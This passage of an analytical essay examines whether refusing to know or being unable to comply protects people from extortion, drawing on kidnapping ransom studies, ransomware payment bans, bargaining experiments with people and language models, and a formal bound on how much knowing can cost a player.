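#### Whether refusing reduces kidnapping

RAND's researchers found little connection in the 1970s between a government's policy on concessions and the number of kidnappings that followed. Brazil gave in, releasing 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador, kidnapped in June 1970, and eventually 70 for the Swiss ambassador, kidnapped that December. Uruguay refused, and guerrillas there killed an American adviser and went on kidnapping. Argentina's government also refused, so guerrillas turned to companies, whose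 payments rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. By the mid-1970s kidnapping had declined in all three countries. Jenkins credits the brutal suppression of the kidnapping groups more than either policy.

Later studies with larger data sets disagree. Brandt and Sandler (2009), in *Hostage taking*, compared the effects of successful negotiations, violent endings and deaths on later incidents, and found that past concessions did most to generate new kidnappings. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, divided countries into three groups by how often kidnappers won concessions over their citizens, and used a statistical model that allows the rate of kidnapping to shift at unknown dates. Successful demands led to 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 per cent more over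 the whole period from 1978.

Jenkins reports the concession rates behind these results. In 2001–2013, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7 per cent of cases involving Americans, 10.4 per cent of those involving Britons, and 23.8 per cent of those involving citizens of ten countries with a reputation for paying. Citizens of the refusing countries were therefore less profitable targets, but not hopeless ones. A kidnapper who cared only about money would find an American as attractive as a citizen of one of the ten countries if he expected the American's ransom to be a little over twice as large.

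Two other studies that Jenkins discusses find no such protection. In a 2015 study for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Loertscher and Milton found little sign that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality. Kidnappers often seized whoever happened to be nearby. Kidnappings of French citizens showed no discernible rise, though news reports often accused France of paying ransoms. In 2017, Mellon, Bergen and Sterman looked at 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped.

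Raw counts can't show whether refusing to pay ransoms protects a country's citizens. The Maryland database records 356 kidnappings of Americans, 149 of Britons, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans, but there are more Americans in dangerous places and more groups that hate their government. Sandler says in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016) that Americans will be the main target whatever their government does, and that paying would make things worse. Testing his claim would require knowing how many people of each nationality were within the kidnappers' reach, and those figures are hard to find.

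The two sets of findings may also be compatible. A large ransom may draw new groups into kidnapping, and these groups may then seize any foreigner they can find. Concessions would then cause more kidnappings, as Brandt and colleagues found, but citizens of paying countries would be no more likely than other foreigners to be victims. Loertscher and Milton allow for this possibility. If it is right, Americans in a region suffer because of other governments' payments, much as clerks who can't open the safe suffer when enough of their colleagues can.

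#### What refusing costs the hostages

Refusing to pay ransom harms hostages who have already been taken. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of hostages from other Western countries. Mellon and colleagues report that eight in ten European Union hostages held by jihadists came home, compared with one in four Americans and one in three Britons.

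These death rates can be compared with the deterrent effect that Brandt and colleagues claim. By their highest estimate, American kidnappings would have been 87 per cent more frequent if the government had made concessions, which means 187 hostages for every 100 taken under the present policy. About 22 of the 187 would die at a death rate of 12 per cent, compared with 47 of the 100 at 47 per cent. On these numbers, refusal prevents many kidnappings but still doubles the deaths. It saves lives only if more than a quarter of American hostages would have died under a policy of paying.

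They might have. Jenkins thinks jihadist hatred of the United States explains much of the gap, and nobody knows how much would remain if Washington paid. The calculation also leaves out the people terrorists kill using ransom money, which Jenkins counts as a separate reason for refusing to pay. But it shows how strong the deterrent has to be when the harm to those who can't pay is so large. The same was true of the keeper, because when an extortionist could do 300 of damage, the keeper's ignorance was worth having only if fewer than one in three extortionists ignored it.

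### Ransomware and large targets

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can sell back the key. Recorded Future notes that most of these attackers want only money, and that policymakers have therefore proposed bans on paying them. North Carolina banned its public bodies from paying in 2021, and Florida did the same in 2022. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

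Such bans apply the idea behind Italy's freeze to organisations, where it may work better. A council would find it hard to buy back its files secretly because it has auditors, budgets and many employees who would have to keep quiet, whereas a family can borrow from friends. The attackers also mostly have no use for a victim who can't pay, unlike the politically motivated kidnappers of Americans.

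But ransomware does much of its harm before anyone makes a demand. A hospital that can't pay has already lost its files, so the ban helps it only if attackers know about the ban beforehand and choose another target. Suppose an attack costs the gang 5 and a ransom brings in 100. Attacking is then profitable if more than one victim in twenty pays. The extortionist in the keeper example, who lost 50 if the keeper couldn't pay, needed more than a one in three chance of payment. A ban that most public bodies obey could therefore fail to deter cheap, indiscriminate attacks, especially if a few still pay through a consultant or an insurer.

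The effect of a ban would be hard to measure for the same reasons as in Italy and New York. Public bodies that pay illegally have a reason to hide the attack, which makes the ban look more effective than it is. Attackers may move to private companies, as the Argentine guerrillas did, so a fall in attacks on public bodies would need to be checked against any rise elsewhere. Attackers may also take months to learn of a new rule, so the first year's figures could make a ban look useless even if it later works.

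Size protected few of the targets in these cases. Argentina's guerrillas raised more from a single kidnapping than Uruguay's did from about thirty bank robberies, and the money came from multinational companies with far more wealth and staff than the guerrillas had. A small group only needs to be able to hurt one employee, and a large company has many employees and can afford a large ransom. After one Coca-Cola executive was held for ransom in Argentina, kidnappers soon took two more. When foreign companies brought their expatriate managers home, the guerrillas seized local employees instead, and the companies felt just as obliged to pay for them.

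## Laboratory tests of choosing not to know

Laboratory experiments, unlike the robbery and kidnapping figures, let researchers offer people free information, count how many turn it down, and control whether their opponents find out.

### Refusing to see a demand

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, had 254 people at the University of Copenhagen bargain in pairs over 100 points. Player A demanded a number of points, and then player B did the same. If the demands totaled 100 or less, each player got what they had demanded; otherwise, both got nothing. Players kept the same role for 15 rounds and faced a randomly chosen opponent in each. Five points were worth one Danish krone, about 18 US cents.

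In the main version, B decided before A moved whether she would see his demand, and A knew her decision. If she was going to see it, he could ask for 99 and leave her to choose between 1 point and nothing. If she wasn't, she couldn't lower her own demand in response to his, so a greedy demand would probably leave him with nothing. Many pairs of demands are then in equilibrium, but Poulsen and Roos expected players to settle on the obvious one, 50 each. B should therefore refuse to look, which would raise her earnings from about 1 point to 50.

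In a second version, B made the same choice but A didn't learn what it was. In a third, B chose after A had made his demand. Refusing to look could not influence A in either version, so theory predicts that B will look. A fourth version gave B no choice and always showed her the demand.

When A could see whether B had chosen to look, fewer than 40 per cent of B players refused in the first round. The share rose above 85 per cent towards the end and averaged 71 per cent overall. The average was only 18 per cent when A couldn't see B's choice, and 11 per cent when B chose after A had made the demand. Most people therefore accepted useful information from the start but needed several rounds to learn to refuse harmful information.

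| | A's average demand | A's average earnings | B's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| B always saw the demand | 60.2 | 48.9 | 34.6 |
| B chose to look, and A knew | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| B refused to look, and A knew | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| B chose to look, and A didn't know | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| B refused to look, and A didn't know | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |

Openly refusing to see the demand earned B about 12 points more than always seeing it. Refusing secretly earned her about 12 points less than looking, because A went on demanding 60 and she could no longer adjust. The people who refused openly may have been better bargainers than those who looked, but that can't explain the whole gain. All B players in the main version, including those who looked, averaged about 42 points, 7 more than those who always saw the demand.

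B's gain from ignorance was much smaller than the 49 points that theory predicts, because A players rarely tried to take nearly everything. When B always saw the demand, about 22 per cent of B players responded to a demand of 65 by asking for more than was left, so that both got nothing, and 70 per cent did so when A demanded 80. At these rates, A would earn about 51 points on average by demanding 65 and 24 by demanding 80, so he gains almost nothing by asking for more than half. B's willingness to lose money over an insulting offer already protected her. Her ignorance mostly helped by making it less likely that both got nothing, and A earned only 3 points less than when she always saw his demand.

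### Why people missed the advantage

Everyone had to answer test questions about the rules correctly before the first round, so few players can have misunderstood them. Poulsen and Roos suggest that giving up information may look irrational, and that people may overlook how their own move changes what others do. B has to think about how A will react to see the point of refusing, whereas she can see the point of looking just by thinking about what she would do with the information.

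Players seem to have learned largely from their own results. B was more likely to refuse to look if refusing had paid her well in earlier rounds, while her past earnings from looking had little clear effect. Players who never refused had no such earnings to learn from. A chain of shops can compare many robberies, but a single shopkeeper may never get a second try, let alone fifteen.

Learning is slower in complicated games. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with a 2006 experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which two firms each chose how much to produce and could commit early or wait. Committing early was best whatever the rival did, yet a substantial share of players waited, and that share fell only slowly. These players also had to learn how output affected profits, which may have hidden the value of committing.

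### Not knowing what an offer does to the other person

Conrads and Irlenbusch (2013), in *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining*, tested a game in which a proposer offers one of two options and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A random draw decides whether their interests conflict. The responder always knows the result, and the proposer chooses whether to learn it.

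| | Proposer gets | Responder gets if interests conflict | Responder gets if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | €6 | €1 | €5 |
| Option B | €4 | €5 | €1 |

A responder who cares only about money accepts either option, since even €1 is better than nothing. The proposer should then always offer A, so knowing the draw doesn't help her. Ignorance can help her only if responders reject offers that seem mean and forgive a proposer who didn't know the draw.

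Conrads's doctoral thesis, *On Fraud, Ignorance, and Lying* (2014), gives the full results of the experiment, in which 592 people in Cologne each played once, so nobody could learn from experience. When the experimenters told the proposer the draw, 11 of 16 responders whose interests conflicted with hers were willing to accept A. When they kept her ignorant and the responders knew this, 15 of 16 were. Proposers earned €5.19 on average in the first case and €5.69 in the second.

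In three more versions, the proposer could look at the draw for free.

| What the responder learned | Proposers who chose not to look | Accepted A in a conflict when the proposer knew | Accepted A in a conflict when she didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the proposer had looked | 24% | 14 of 35 | 7 of 12 |
| Whether she knew the draw, when half of all attempts to look failed | 24% | 8 of 20 | 21 of 31 |
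| Nothing about her choice | 12% | 8 of 16, whether or not she knew | 8 of 16, whether or not she knew |

A proposer who looks can offer B when interests conflict and A when they agree. Responders almost always accepted these offers, so she can expect about €5. A proposer who doesn't look does best by offering A, which earns her 3 + 3a on average, where a is the chance that a responder accepts A in a conflict. She therefore earns more by not looking only if a is above two thirds. When responders knew that she had chosen not to look, a was 58 per cent, and ignorance cost her about 25 cents. When her ignorance might have been an accident, a was 68 per cent, so she could expect barely more than €5. Only proposers whom the experimenters had kept ignorant gained much.

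One group had 12 responders, so the gap between 58 and 40 per cent may be due to chance. The gap between 68 and 40 per cent in the next row is borderline statistically significant.

Responders departed from the theory because they judged the proposer's intentions as well as the money. They rejected A more often when the proposer had chosen to look and could see the conflict than when the experimenters had told the proposer the draw. Responders reacted more mildly to deliberate ignorance than Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011) had predicted in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, an earlier version of the study. The prediction was that responders would think it as bad as knowingly making the same offer.

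The three quarters of proposers who looked may not have missed an advantage. Of the 35 who found a conflict in the version with a visible choice, 32 offered B, so many probably wanted to be fair. Most also doubted that ignorance would work, since only 26 of the 71 who answered the question expected responders to accept A from a proposer who hadn't looked. Of the 23 who chose not to look, 19 expected responders to accept, and one explained that she had wanted an excuse for offering A.

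Ignorance protects less when it only gives someone an excuse than when it makes them unable to respond to a demand. The ignorant proposer could still have offered B, whereas player B in the Copenhagen game couldn't adjust to a demand she hadn't seen. An extortionist who wants a safe opened has no reason to care whether the keeper is to blame for not knowing the combination.

### Avoiding knowledge to excuse selfishness

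Conrads and Irlenbusch adapted their payoffs from an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) on a different motive for ignorance. In that experiment, one person chose between two options and the other had no say. Many of the choosers declined to find out whether the option that paid them more would hurt the other person, and then took it. Their ignorance had no strategic use, because the other person could not respond, but it let them act selfishly while still thinking of themselves as fair.

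The version in which responders learned nothing about the proposer's choice helps to separate the two motives. A proposer who only wants a clear conscience should avoid the information whether or not anybody notices. Only 4 of 32 proposers avoided it, half the rate in the other versions, which suggests that some proposers in those versions stayed ignorant so that responders would see it. These numbers are small. The fall in Copenhagen from 71 per cent to 18 per cent when A couldn't see B's choice is much clearer evidence of a strategic motive.

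People may also avoid looking to protect their reputation. In *To know or not to know?* (2015), observers learned whether a decision maker had chosen to look at the payoffs. The paper concludes that looking signals selfishness. Someone who avoids information for this reason cares how other people react, but isn't protecting herself from a threat.

### Experiments on bargaining power

None of these experiments varies the players' relative power while letting one of them choose ignorance, so none directly tests whether ignorance is worth less to a stronger party. Conrads remarks that a take-it-or-leave-it offer already puts the proposer in a strong position and that a weaker proposer might have more reason to remain ignorant, but does not test this.

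The two main experiments loosely fit the idea that ignorance is worth less to the stronger party. In the Copenhagen game, B was the weaker player because she moved second, and B players who openly refused to look at the demand earned about a third more than those who always saw it. In Cologne, the proposers were the stronger players, and those whom the experimenters kept ignorant earned about a tenth more than the informed ones. But the players were ignorant of different things and the payoffs differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

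Gehrig, Güth and Levínský ran the closest experiment on outside options, which Conrads and Irlenbusch summarise. A proposer could buy information about what the responder would get by rejecting the offer. Responders accepted more often when they knew whether the proposer had this information, but this doesn't show whether ignorance helps a weak proposer more than a strong one.

Poulsen and Tan (2007) come closest to testing how the ability to punish affects strategic ignorance. Responders set the smallest offer they would accept, and proposers could look at this figure for free. A third of proposers didn't look, and offered half. The others offered exactly the minimum. Responders set higher minimums when proposers could look than when they couldn't. This fits Schelling's prediction that a threat works better when its target can hear it, but the experiment did not make some responders more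 able to punish than others.

A small change to the Copenhagen game would directly test whether ignorance is worth less to a stronger party. Suppose B received 30 points whenever the two players failed to agree. If she could see A's demand, he could ask for 69, and she would take 31. If she refused to look and both still asked for half, she would get 50. Ignorance would then be worth 19 points to her, instead of 49 in the original game. If the payment were 50 or more, ignorance would be worth nothing unless A lowered his demand below half.

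### Language models

As of November 2026, no published experiment seems to let a language model decline information for strategic advantage. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) puts two models in a repeated game where each can attack or do nothing, but its basic instructions don't let them choose what to know. Other experiments assign ignorance to the models instead of letting them choose it.

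In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of identical models haggle over cheap groceries for up to six rounds. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. Each buyer had a highest acceptable price and each seller a lowest one, and they varied who knew the other's limit. With every model, a player who alone knew both limits took less than half of the gain from the deal, although game theory predicts that such a player will take most of it. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took 58 to 70 per cent of the gain. When only the buyer knew both, the seller took 62 to 68 per cent. When both knew, they split the gain roughly equally.

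Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the informed model tended to concede towards the uninformed model's ambitious opening price. The uninformed model gained, but perhaps only because the informed model bargained badly. People have done the reverse in some experiments, such as Roth and Murnighan's 1982 study, where negotiators made lower offers to opponents who didn't know how much money there was to share.

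Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models in trading, bargaining and auctions, and varied how much information all the agents in a game received about one another. One bargaining game was scored from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split. When the agents learned each other's exact limits, instead of only whether a profitable deal existed, the average score fell from 0.71 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7 but rose from 0.71 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, exact information cut the gains that Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved from 95 to 64 per cent of the maximum, because buyers offered less than sellers asked and profitable trades fell through.

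In Erdogan and colleagues' study, more information sometimes made the models greedier and left them worse off as a group. But the researchers changed every agent's information at once, so the results can't show whether a single agent would gain by visibly refusing to learn its opponent's limit.

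## Why the protection is worth less to the stronger party

The experiments leave open whether ignorance protects a stronger party less. We can also approach the question through the keeper's example, by working out what her ignorance is worth over a year and how that would change if she became more capable.

### The yearly value of the keeper's ignorance

Suppose the keeper has a chance t = 0.2 of meeting an extortionist in any year, and a chance b = 0.1 of blocking him, so that he can neither harm her nor make her pay. As before, complying costs her c = 100 and the harm costs her h = 300. If she doesn't know the combination, there is a chance s = 0.1 that he doesn't notice or believe this and harms her anyway. Knowing it would also be worth u = 5 a year to her, since she wouldn't have to wait for the owner whenever she needed change. The figures are illustrative.

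An extortionist gets past her defences in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of years. If she knows the combination, she pays him, which costs her 18 a year on average. If she doesn't know it, one in ten of these extortionists harms her, which costs 0.18 × 0.1 × 300 = 5.4 a year. Her ignorance therefore saves her 12.6 a year and costs her 5 in convenience, for a net gain of 7.6. In symbols, the yearly value of not knowing is

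t(1 − b)(c − sh) − u

This holds as long as the harm is at least as bad as paying. The table changes one thing at a time. Where the value is negative, she would be better off learning the combination.

| What changes | Yearly value of not knowing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +7.6 |
| She blocks 99 extortionists in 100 | −4.86 |
| The worst harm anyone can do her is 20 | −1.4 at most |
| The combination is worth 50 a year in everyday use | −37.4 |
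| Four extortionists in ten miss or doubt her inability | −8.6 |
| She could regain the combination for 20 | −8.6 |

Greater capability could plausibly cause any of these changes, though some are more plausible than others. Two other terms in the formula probably move the opposite way.

When she blocks more extortionists, ignorance saves her less, but she still loses the same 5 in convenience. The saving equals the loss when she blocks about 64 per cent of them. A stronger party can pay for guards and better doors, and may find an attacker before he acts. Schelling writes in "The Diplomacy of Violence", the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that a country with enough force can repel an enemy without appealing to his wishes, and that how much is enough depends on what the enemy has. So b, the share she blocks, depends on the gap between the two sides. It also counts only attacks that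 fail to hurt her. A stronger safe door stops a thief but does not protect the clerk standing in front of it, so we are assuming that protection against harm improves along with her other defences.

**Harm.** If an extortionist can do at most 20 of harm, a keeper who knows the combination refuses to pay 100. He can get at most 20 out of her, so knowing the combination costs her no more than 0.18 × 20 = 3.6 a year. That is less than the 5 she gains from everyday use, even if no extortionist ever misreads her. A stronger party may well be harder to hurt, because it has spare staff, copies of its files and money for repairs. But it may also own more things to attack, as a chain with a hundred shops does, even though it can survive the loss of one.

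Greater harm makes ignorance more valuable only up to a point. With the other figures unchanged, not knowing is worth most, 11.2 a year, when the harm is exactly 100. Beyond that, the payment stays at 100, because that is all the safe holds, but each mistake by an extortionist does the keeper more harm. Ignorance is worth having only if the harm is between about 31 and 722, so a keeper who is either very easy or almost impossible to hurt is better off knowing the combination.

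People who can do more with a fact usually gain more by knowing it. A clerk who knows the combination can make change, while a manager who knows it can also pay suppliers, take cash to the bank and notice when some is missing. At 50 a year, the combination would be worth far more to the manager than any protection she got from not knowing it. But capability can also make a fact less useful. In the box game, a player who could open both boxes would win without the friend's tip, so the tip would be worth nothing to her. Likewise, a keeper with a good drill has little use for the combination.

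**Doubt.** Because the combination is useful day to day, ignorance is now worthwhile only if s is below about 0.24, instead of one third. A capable keeper who claims ignorance is also harder to believe, like the locksmith who says he can't open a safe. This is one reason Schelling calls intelligence, skill, money and strength "by no means universal advantages" in bargaining. The keeper may have more ways of secretly knowing the combination, so checking should take an extortionist more effort.

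Such costs can matter even when they are small. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games where one player moves first, a small cost of observing her move leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as if nobody could see it. If the extortionist were certain that every keeper was ignorant, he would not pay even a small cost to check. Each keeper could then learn the combination unnoticed and gain 5 a year, so the extortionist would be wrong to be certain. The paper adds that commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational. A sign that anyone can read for free also avoids the problem, and a rich company can afford convincing proof, such as an outside auditor or a time lock made by somebody else. It is therefore uncertain whether s rises with capability.

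**Regaining the knowledge.** A keeper who could find the combination for 20 would do so and pay, so her ignorance would only add to her loss. The cost of regaining the knowledge is the term most closely tied to capability, since being capable partly means being able to find things out. Ignorance protects her only if finding the combination costs more than 200, and a clever clerk may find it for less when a dull one would not. Cleverness doesn't help with a timer, though, so a strong party that wants to be unable to do something should rely on lacking access rather than knowledge.

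The number of extortionists and the amount at stake probably make ignorance worth more to the stronger party. Strong parties tend to own more, which is why the Argentine guerrillas chose multinational companies. If the keeper met an extortionist in 60 per cent of years instead of 20, her ignorance would be worth 32.8 a year. If the safe held 250, her ignorance would be worth 34.6. A stronger keeper has less reason to stay ignorant only if her other advantages outweigh these two effects.

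Several fairly small advantages can together make the value of her ignorance negative. Suppose she attracts twice as many extortionists as before, so that t is 0.4. She blocks half of them, a fifth of the rest misread her, and the combination is worth 10 a year. Her ignorance is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 × (100 − 60) − 10 = −2. None of the last three changes would have made it negative by itself. But nobody seems to have measured how any of these terms varies with capability. Mattsson and colleagues, whose models of AI advice give the attacker and the defender similar abilities, mention unequal capacity as a topic for later work.

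### The most that knowing can cost

The formula requires guessing six numbers. A cruder limit requires guessing only one and applies to any game. The proof is short enough to check, though it doesn't come from the literature.

Let v(a, x, θ) be a player's payoff when she does a, the other side does x and the state of the world is θ. Her dependence, D, is the most that the other side's choice can change her payoff when her own choice and the state are fixed, which is the largest possible difference between v(a, x, θ) and v(a, x′, θ).

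Suppose she knows the state θ. She can then work out the lowest payoff the other side could leave her with after each of her acts, and choose the act for which that payoff is highest. Let w(θ) be the payoff this guarantees her. In equilibrium she gets at least w(θ) in every state, because otherwise she would switch to that act.

Now suppose she doesn't know the state. She does some act a, and the other side does x. Her payoff is at most D better than the worst that a could have brought her in that state. That worst case can't be better than w(θ), since w(θ) is the best worst case available. So in every state

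v(a, x, θ) ≤ w(θ) + D

An uninformed player's average payoff over the states is at most D more than the average of w(θ), and an informed player's is at least that average. Being informed can therefore lower her average payoff by at most D.

An informed player can ignore what she has learned, just as someone deciding alone can. Other people may still react to her knowing it, but their reaction can lower her payoff from any act by at most D. If nobody else can affect her, D is zero and information can't hurt her.

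In the guessing game of Mattsson and colleagues, the attacker's move changes the defender's payoff by 2 if she guesses correctly or declines, and doesn't change it if she guesses wrong. So D is 2, and the adviser lowers her payoff by 1. The table compares D with the actual loss in other games described earlier.

| Game | Payoff without the knowledge | Payoff with it | Loss | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
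| Guessing game with a private adviser | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Strong or weak defender whose adviser publishes | 2 | −3.5 | 5.5 | 13 |
| Manufacturer who sees her rival's move | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Card player who is seen to look | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Box game in which the house can cancel | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Keeper facing an extortionist who is sure to come | 0 | −100 | 100 | 300 |

The loss is well below D in most rows, but no lower limit holds in general. In a version of the guessing game where a correct guess pays the defender only 0.01 more than declining, whatever the attacker does, D is still 2. An informed defender guesses to gain the extra 0.01, the attacker responds by playing L, and the defender gets 1.01 instead of 3, a loss of 1.99.

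D is an upper bound on how much knowing can hurt a player, but in other games it greatly overstates the danger. Where one player's gain is always the other's loss, more information can't hurt a player, as *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) confirms, yet D may be large. In the treasure hunt, for example, a rival's choice can change the searcher's payoff by one half, but she gains a quarter by learning where the treasure is.

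The limit can still settle some questions quickly. The keeper's dependence is 300 in the 18 per cent of years when an extortionist gets through and zero in the others, so it averages 54 a year. After subtracting the 5 she gains from everyday use, her ignorance can't be worth more than 49 a year. If she blocks 99 extortionists in 100, her dependence averages only 0.6 a year, which is less than 5, so she should learn the combination however much is in the safe and however well outsiders can judge what she knows. If she blocks one in ten and the combination is worth 50 a year, the limit doesn't settle the question, because 54 is more than 50. Settling it takes the full formula, which gives −37.4.

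#### Many opponents, fewer options

Azrieli and Shmaya (2011), in *Lipschitz Games*, define a similar quantity, the Lipschitz constant of a game, which is the most that any player's payoff can change when one opponent changes strategy. They use it to study when large games have stable outcomes in which nobody needs to act at random. If the constant is small enough given the number of players, each player's payoff depends almost entirely on her own actions.

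Their constant covers one opponent at a time, whereas D has to include everyone who might react to the same news. Suppose a company has a thousand customers and loses 1 for each one who leaves. A single customer has no power over it. But if all of them would leave on learning that it had collected certain facts about them, its dependence is 1,000. A party may be far stronger than any one of its opponents and still depend heavily on them together.

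Azrieli and Shmaya also mention another measure, which counts only how much an opponent can change the difference in payoff between two of a player's own options. It suits their purpose, but it would miss the loss that comes from knowing. In the guessing game, a correct guess beats declining by 1 whatever the attacker does, so he has no influence over that difference. The defender still loses 1 by having an adviser, because the attacker can lower her payoff from both options.

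The proof works for inability as well. Anything a person does while some options are closed to her, she could also do if they were open, and the other side's reaction could lower her payoff by at most D. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) makes the underlying point that, in two-player games, extra options never lower the payoff a player can guarantee herself, though they may lower her equilibrium payoff. D limits the gap between these two payoffs. It also limits the value of any commitment device, since such devices only remove or penalise a player's options. Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, study how much a player can gain by committing in various types of games, using measures like those economists use for the harm from selfish behaviour. Calculating D takes less information, because it requires only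 the player's own payoffs.

A strong player may still gain from committing itself in advance if its payoff depends on what the other side does. *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (2021) studies contests in which two sides divide limited budgets among several battlefields. The stronger side has more to spend, but its payoff still depends on where the opponent fights. It can sometimes gain by announcing how much it will spend on one battlefield, if that battlefield is valuable enough and the amount exceeds the opponent's whole budget.

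#### What the proof assumes

The keeper must act in her own interest once she knows. She doesn't have to predict the other side correctly, since she can always choose the act with the best worst case, but she may lose more than D if she panics or misunderstands what she has learned. She must also have no preference for ignorance itself, unlike a patient who refuses a genetic test and would be worse off knowing the result even if nobody else could affect her.

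D has to cover everyone who might react and everything they might do, including anything they would do only because they found out what she knows. For example, if the calculation had left out executions, knowing how Stalin's wife died would have looked harmless. Finally, the information has to be free, and it can affect the results of her acts only through other people's reactions.

The proof doesn't require the other side to be rational. It also holds whichever equilibria one compares, a choice that Bertschinger and colleagues consider arbitrary.

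#### Dependence and strength

Strength, wealth and cleverness don't appear in the proof, and they lower the maximum value of ignorance only if they also lower D. A hermit with no money or skills who lives where nobody can reach him has nothing to gain from strategic ignorance, because nobody can hurt him for what he knows. A large company that depends on one irreplaceable engineer may have a great deal to gain.

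The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, traced differences in power between people to how much each depends on the other for things they value. On that definition, the more powerful party is the less dependent one, so the claim that ignorance protects it less is close to a tautology. If power instead means money, weapons or intelligence, the claim is empirical and may be false, since it depends on whether those things make a party harder to hurt.

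Schelling points out that armies once had to defeat the enemy's forces before they could do much harm to the people behind them, so a country with a stronger army was also harder to hurt. With nuclear weapons, a country can devastate another without first beating its army. The strongest country in the world may therefore depend on its rivals' choices as much as a far weaker country does.

### Coercion, brute force and the weaker party

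For the weaker party, inability often becomes more valuable as the stronger party grows more dangerous. It didn't in the keeper's example, because the safe held only 100 and the extortionist couldn't ask for more. Suppose instead that she could give up as much as 1,000, and that he demands as much as his threat can get him. The other figures stay the same.

| Harm he can do | Most he can make her pay | Yearly value of her inability |
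|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | −1.8 |
| 300 | 300 | +43.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | +157 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | +139 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | −5 |

Being unable to comply becomes more valuable to the threatened person as the threatener can do more harm, until he can frighten her into giving up everything she has. Beyond that point, he gains nothing from being able to do more harm, but each mistake about whether she can comply hurts her more. If he can do 10,000 of damage, her inability benefits her overall only if fewer than about one in ten such people misread her. People facing a very powerful adversary therefore have the most to gain from being unable to comply, but they also need the most convincing proof of it.

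All this assumes that the stronger party needs the weaker party's help. Schelling distinguishes coercion, which makes somebody prefer to give a thing up, from brute force, which takes it. Brute force depends on the enemy's strength, while coercion depends on his wants and fears. A driver who threatens a collision hopes that the other driver values his car and is in control of it, so the threat would be useless against an unmanned vehicle. A tank can push through regardless of what the other driver wants. Ignorance and inability weaken the other side's reasons for making a threat, so they don't protect against brute force.

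The change from one to the other can be sudden. If drilling the safe open costs the extortionist more than the 100 inside, he needs the keeper, and her ignorance protects both her and the money. Once a better drill brings the cost below 100, he can take the money without her. He may also be able to take only part of it without her. In the original example, suppose he could carry off some of the 100 whether or not she knew the combination, and had to threaten her for the rest. If he could take more than about 42 alone, her ignorance would save less than it costs each year.

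A stronger party can seize some things more easily than others. Schelling writes that "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". An army can seize land, drive people off it or lock them up, but it can't make them work, talk or govern a province for it unless they choose to. He compares this to a police officer bringing in a prisoner. The officer can knock him unconscious, but to make him walk to jail she has to cause him pain that stops when he walks. A weaker party's inability therefore protects it longest when the stronger party wants labour, consent or a secret it can't work out for itself, and gives less protection when the stronger party wants cash or territory.

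Slantchev gives an example of a weaker country that the stronger one needed. Bulgaria was Germany's ally in the Second World War, and he says that when Berlin ordered it to deport its 50,000 Jews, the church helped to hide them. King Boris III went hunting for two weeks so that German threats couldn't reach him until the Jews were hidden. Slantchev gives no source for this, and he doesn't mention the more than 11,000 Jews whom the Bulgarian authorities rounded up in occupied Thrace and Macedonia and handed over to the Germans. If Slantchev is right about the king, his absence worked because Germany relied on Bulgarian officials to find and move people. If German troops had done this themselves, they would have had no reason to look for the king.

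Stronger parties may also use coercion where brute force would be slow or expensive. When villagers fled into the bush, colonial armies burned their empty houses until they came back and submitted. In 1868, General Sheridan attacked the Cheyenne in their winter camps, when they couldn't move their animals or their villages. In both cases the army could win any battle but couldn't easily catch people who didn't want to fight, so it threatened the homes and food they had left behind or couldn't move. Being hard to reach protected these people from capture but not from this coercion.

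A weaker party that visibly can't comply is of no use as a target for threats, but if it is in the stronger party's way, the stronger party may then have less reason to leave it alive. Schelling repeats an account of Genghis Khan, who early in his career killed the people he defeated because he thought they would always be a danger to him. He later learned to march captives ahead of his army so that their relatives would be afraid to resist. The early killings were not threats, so being unable to meet a demand would not have protected anyone from them. Schelling similarly distinguishes killings of Native Americans that were meant to make others behave from killings of people who were living on land that somebody else wanted.

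## When a stronger party still gains from binding itself

A stronger party has less to gain from ignorance if its strength makes other people's choices matter less to it. Strength doesn't always have this effect. The stronger party may face a much weaker adversary that can still hurt it badly, want something that only weaker parties can give, or have rivals elsewhere.

### A weak adversary that can do great harm once

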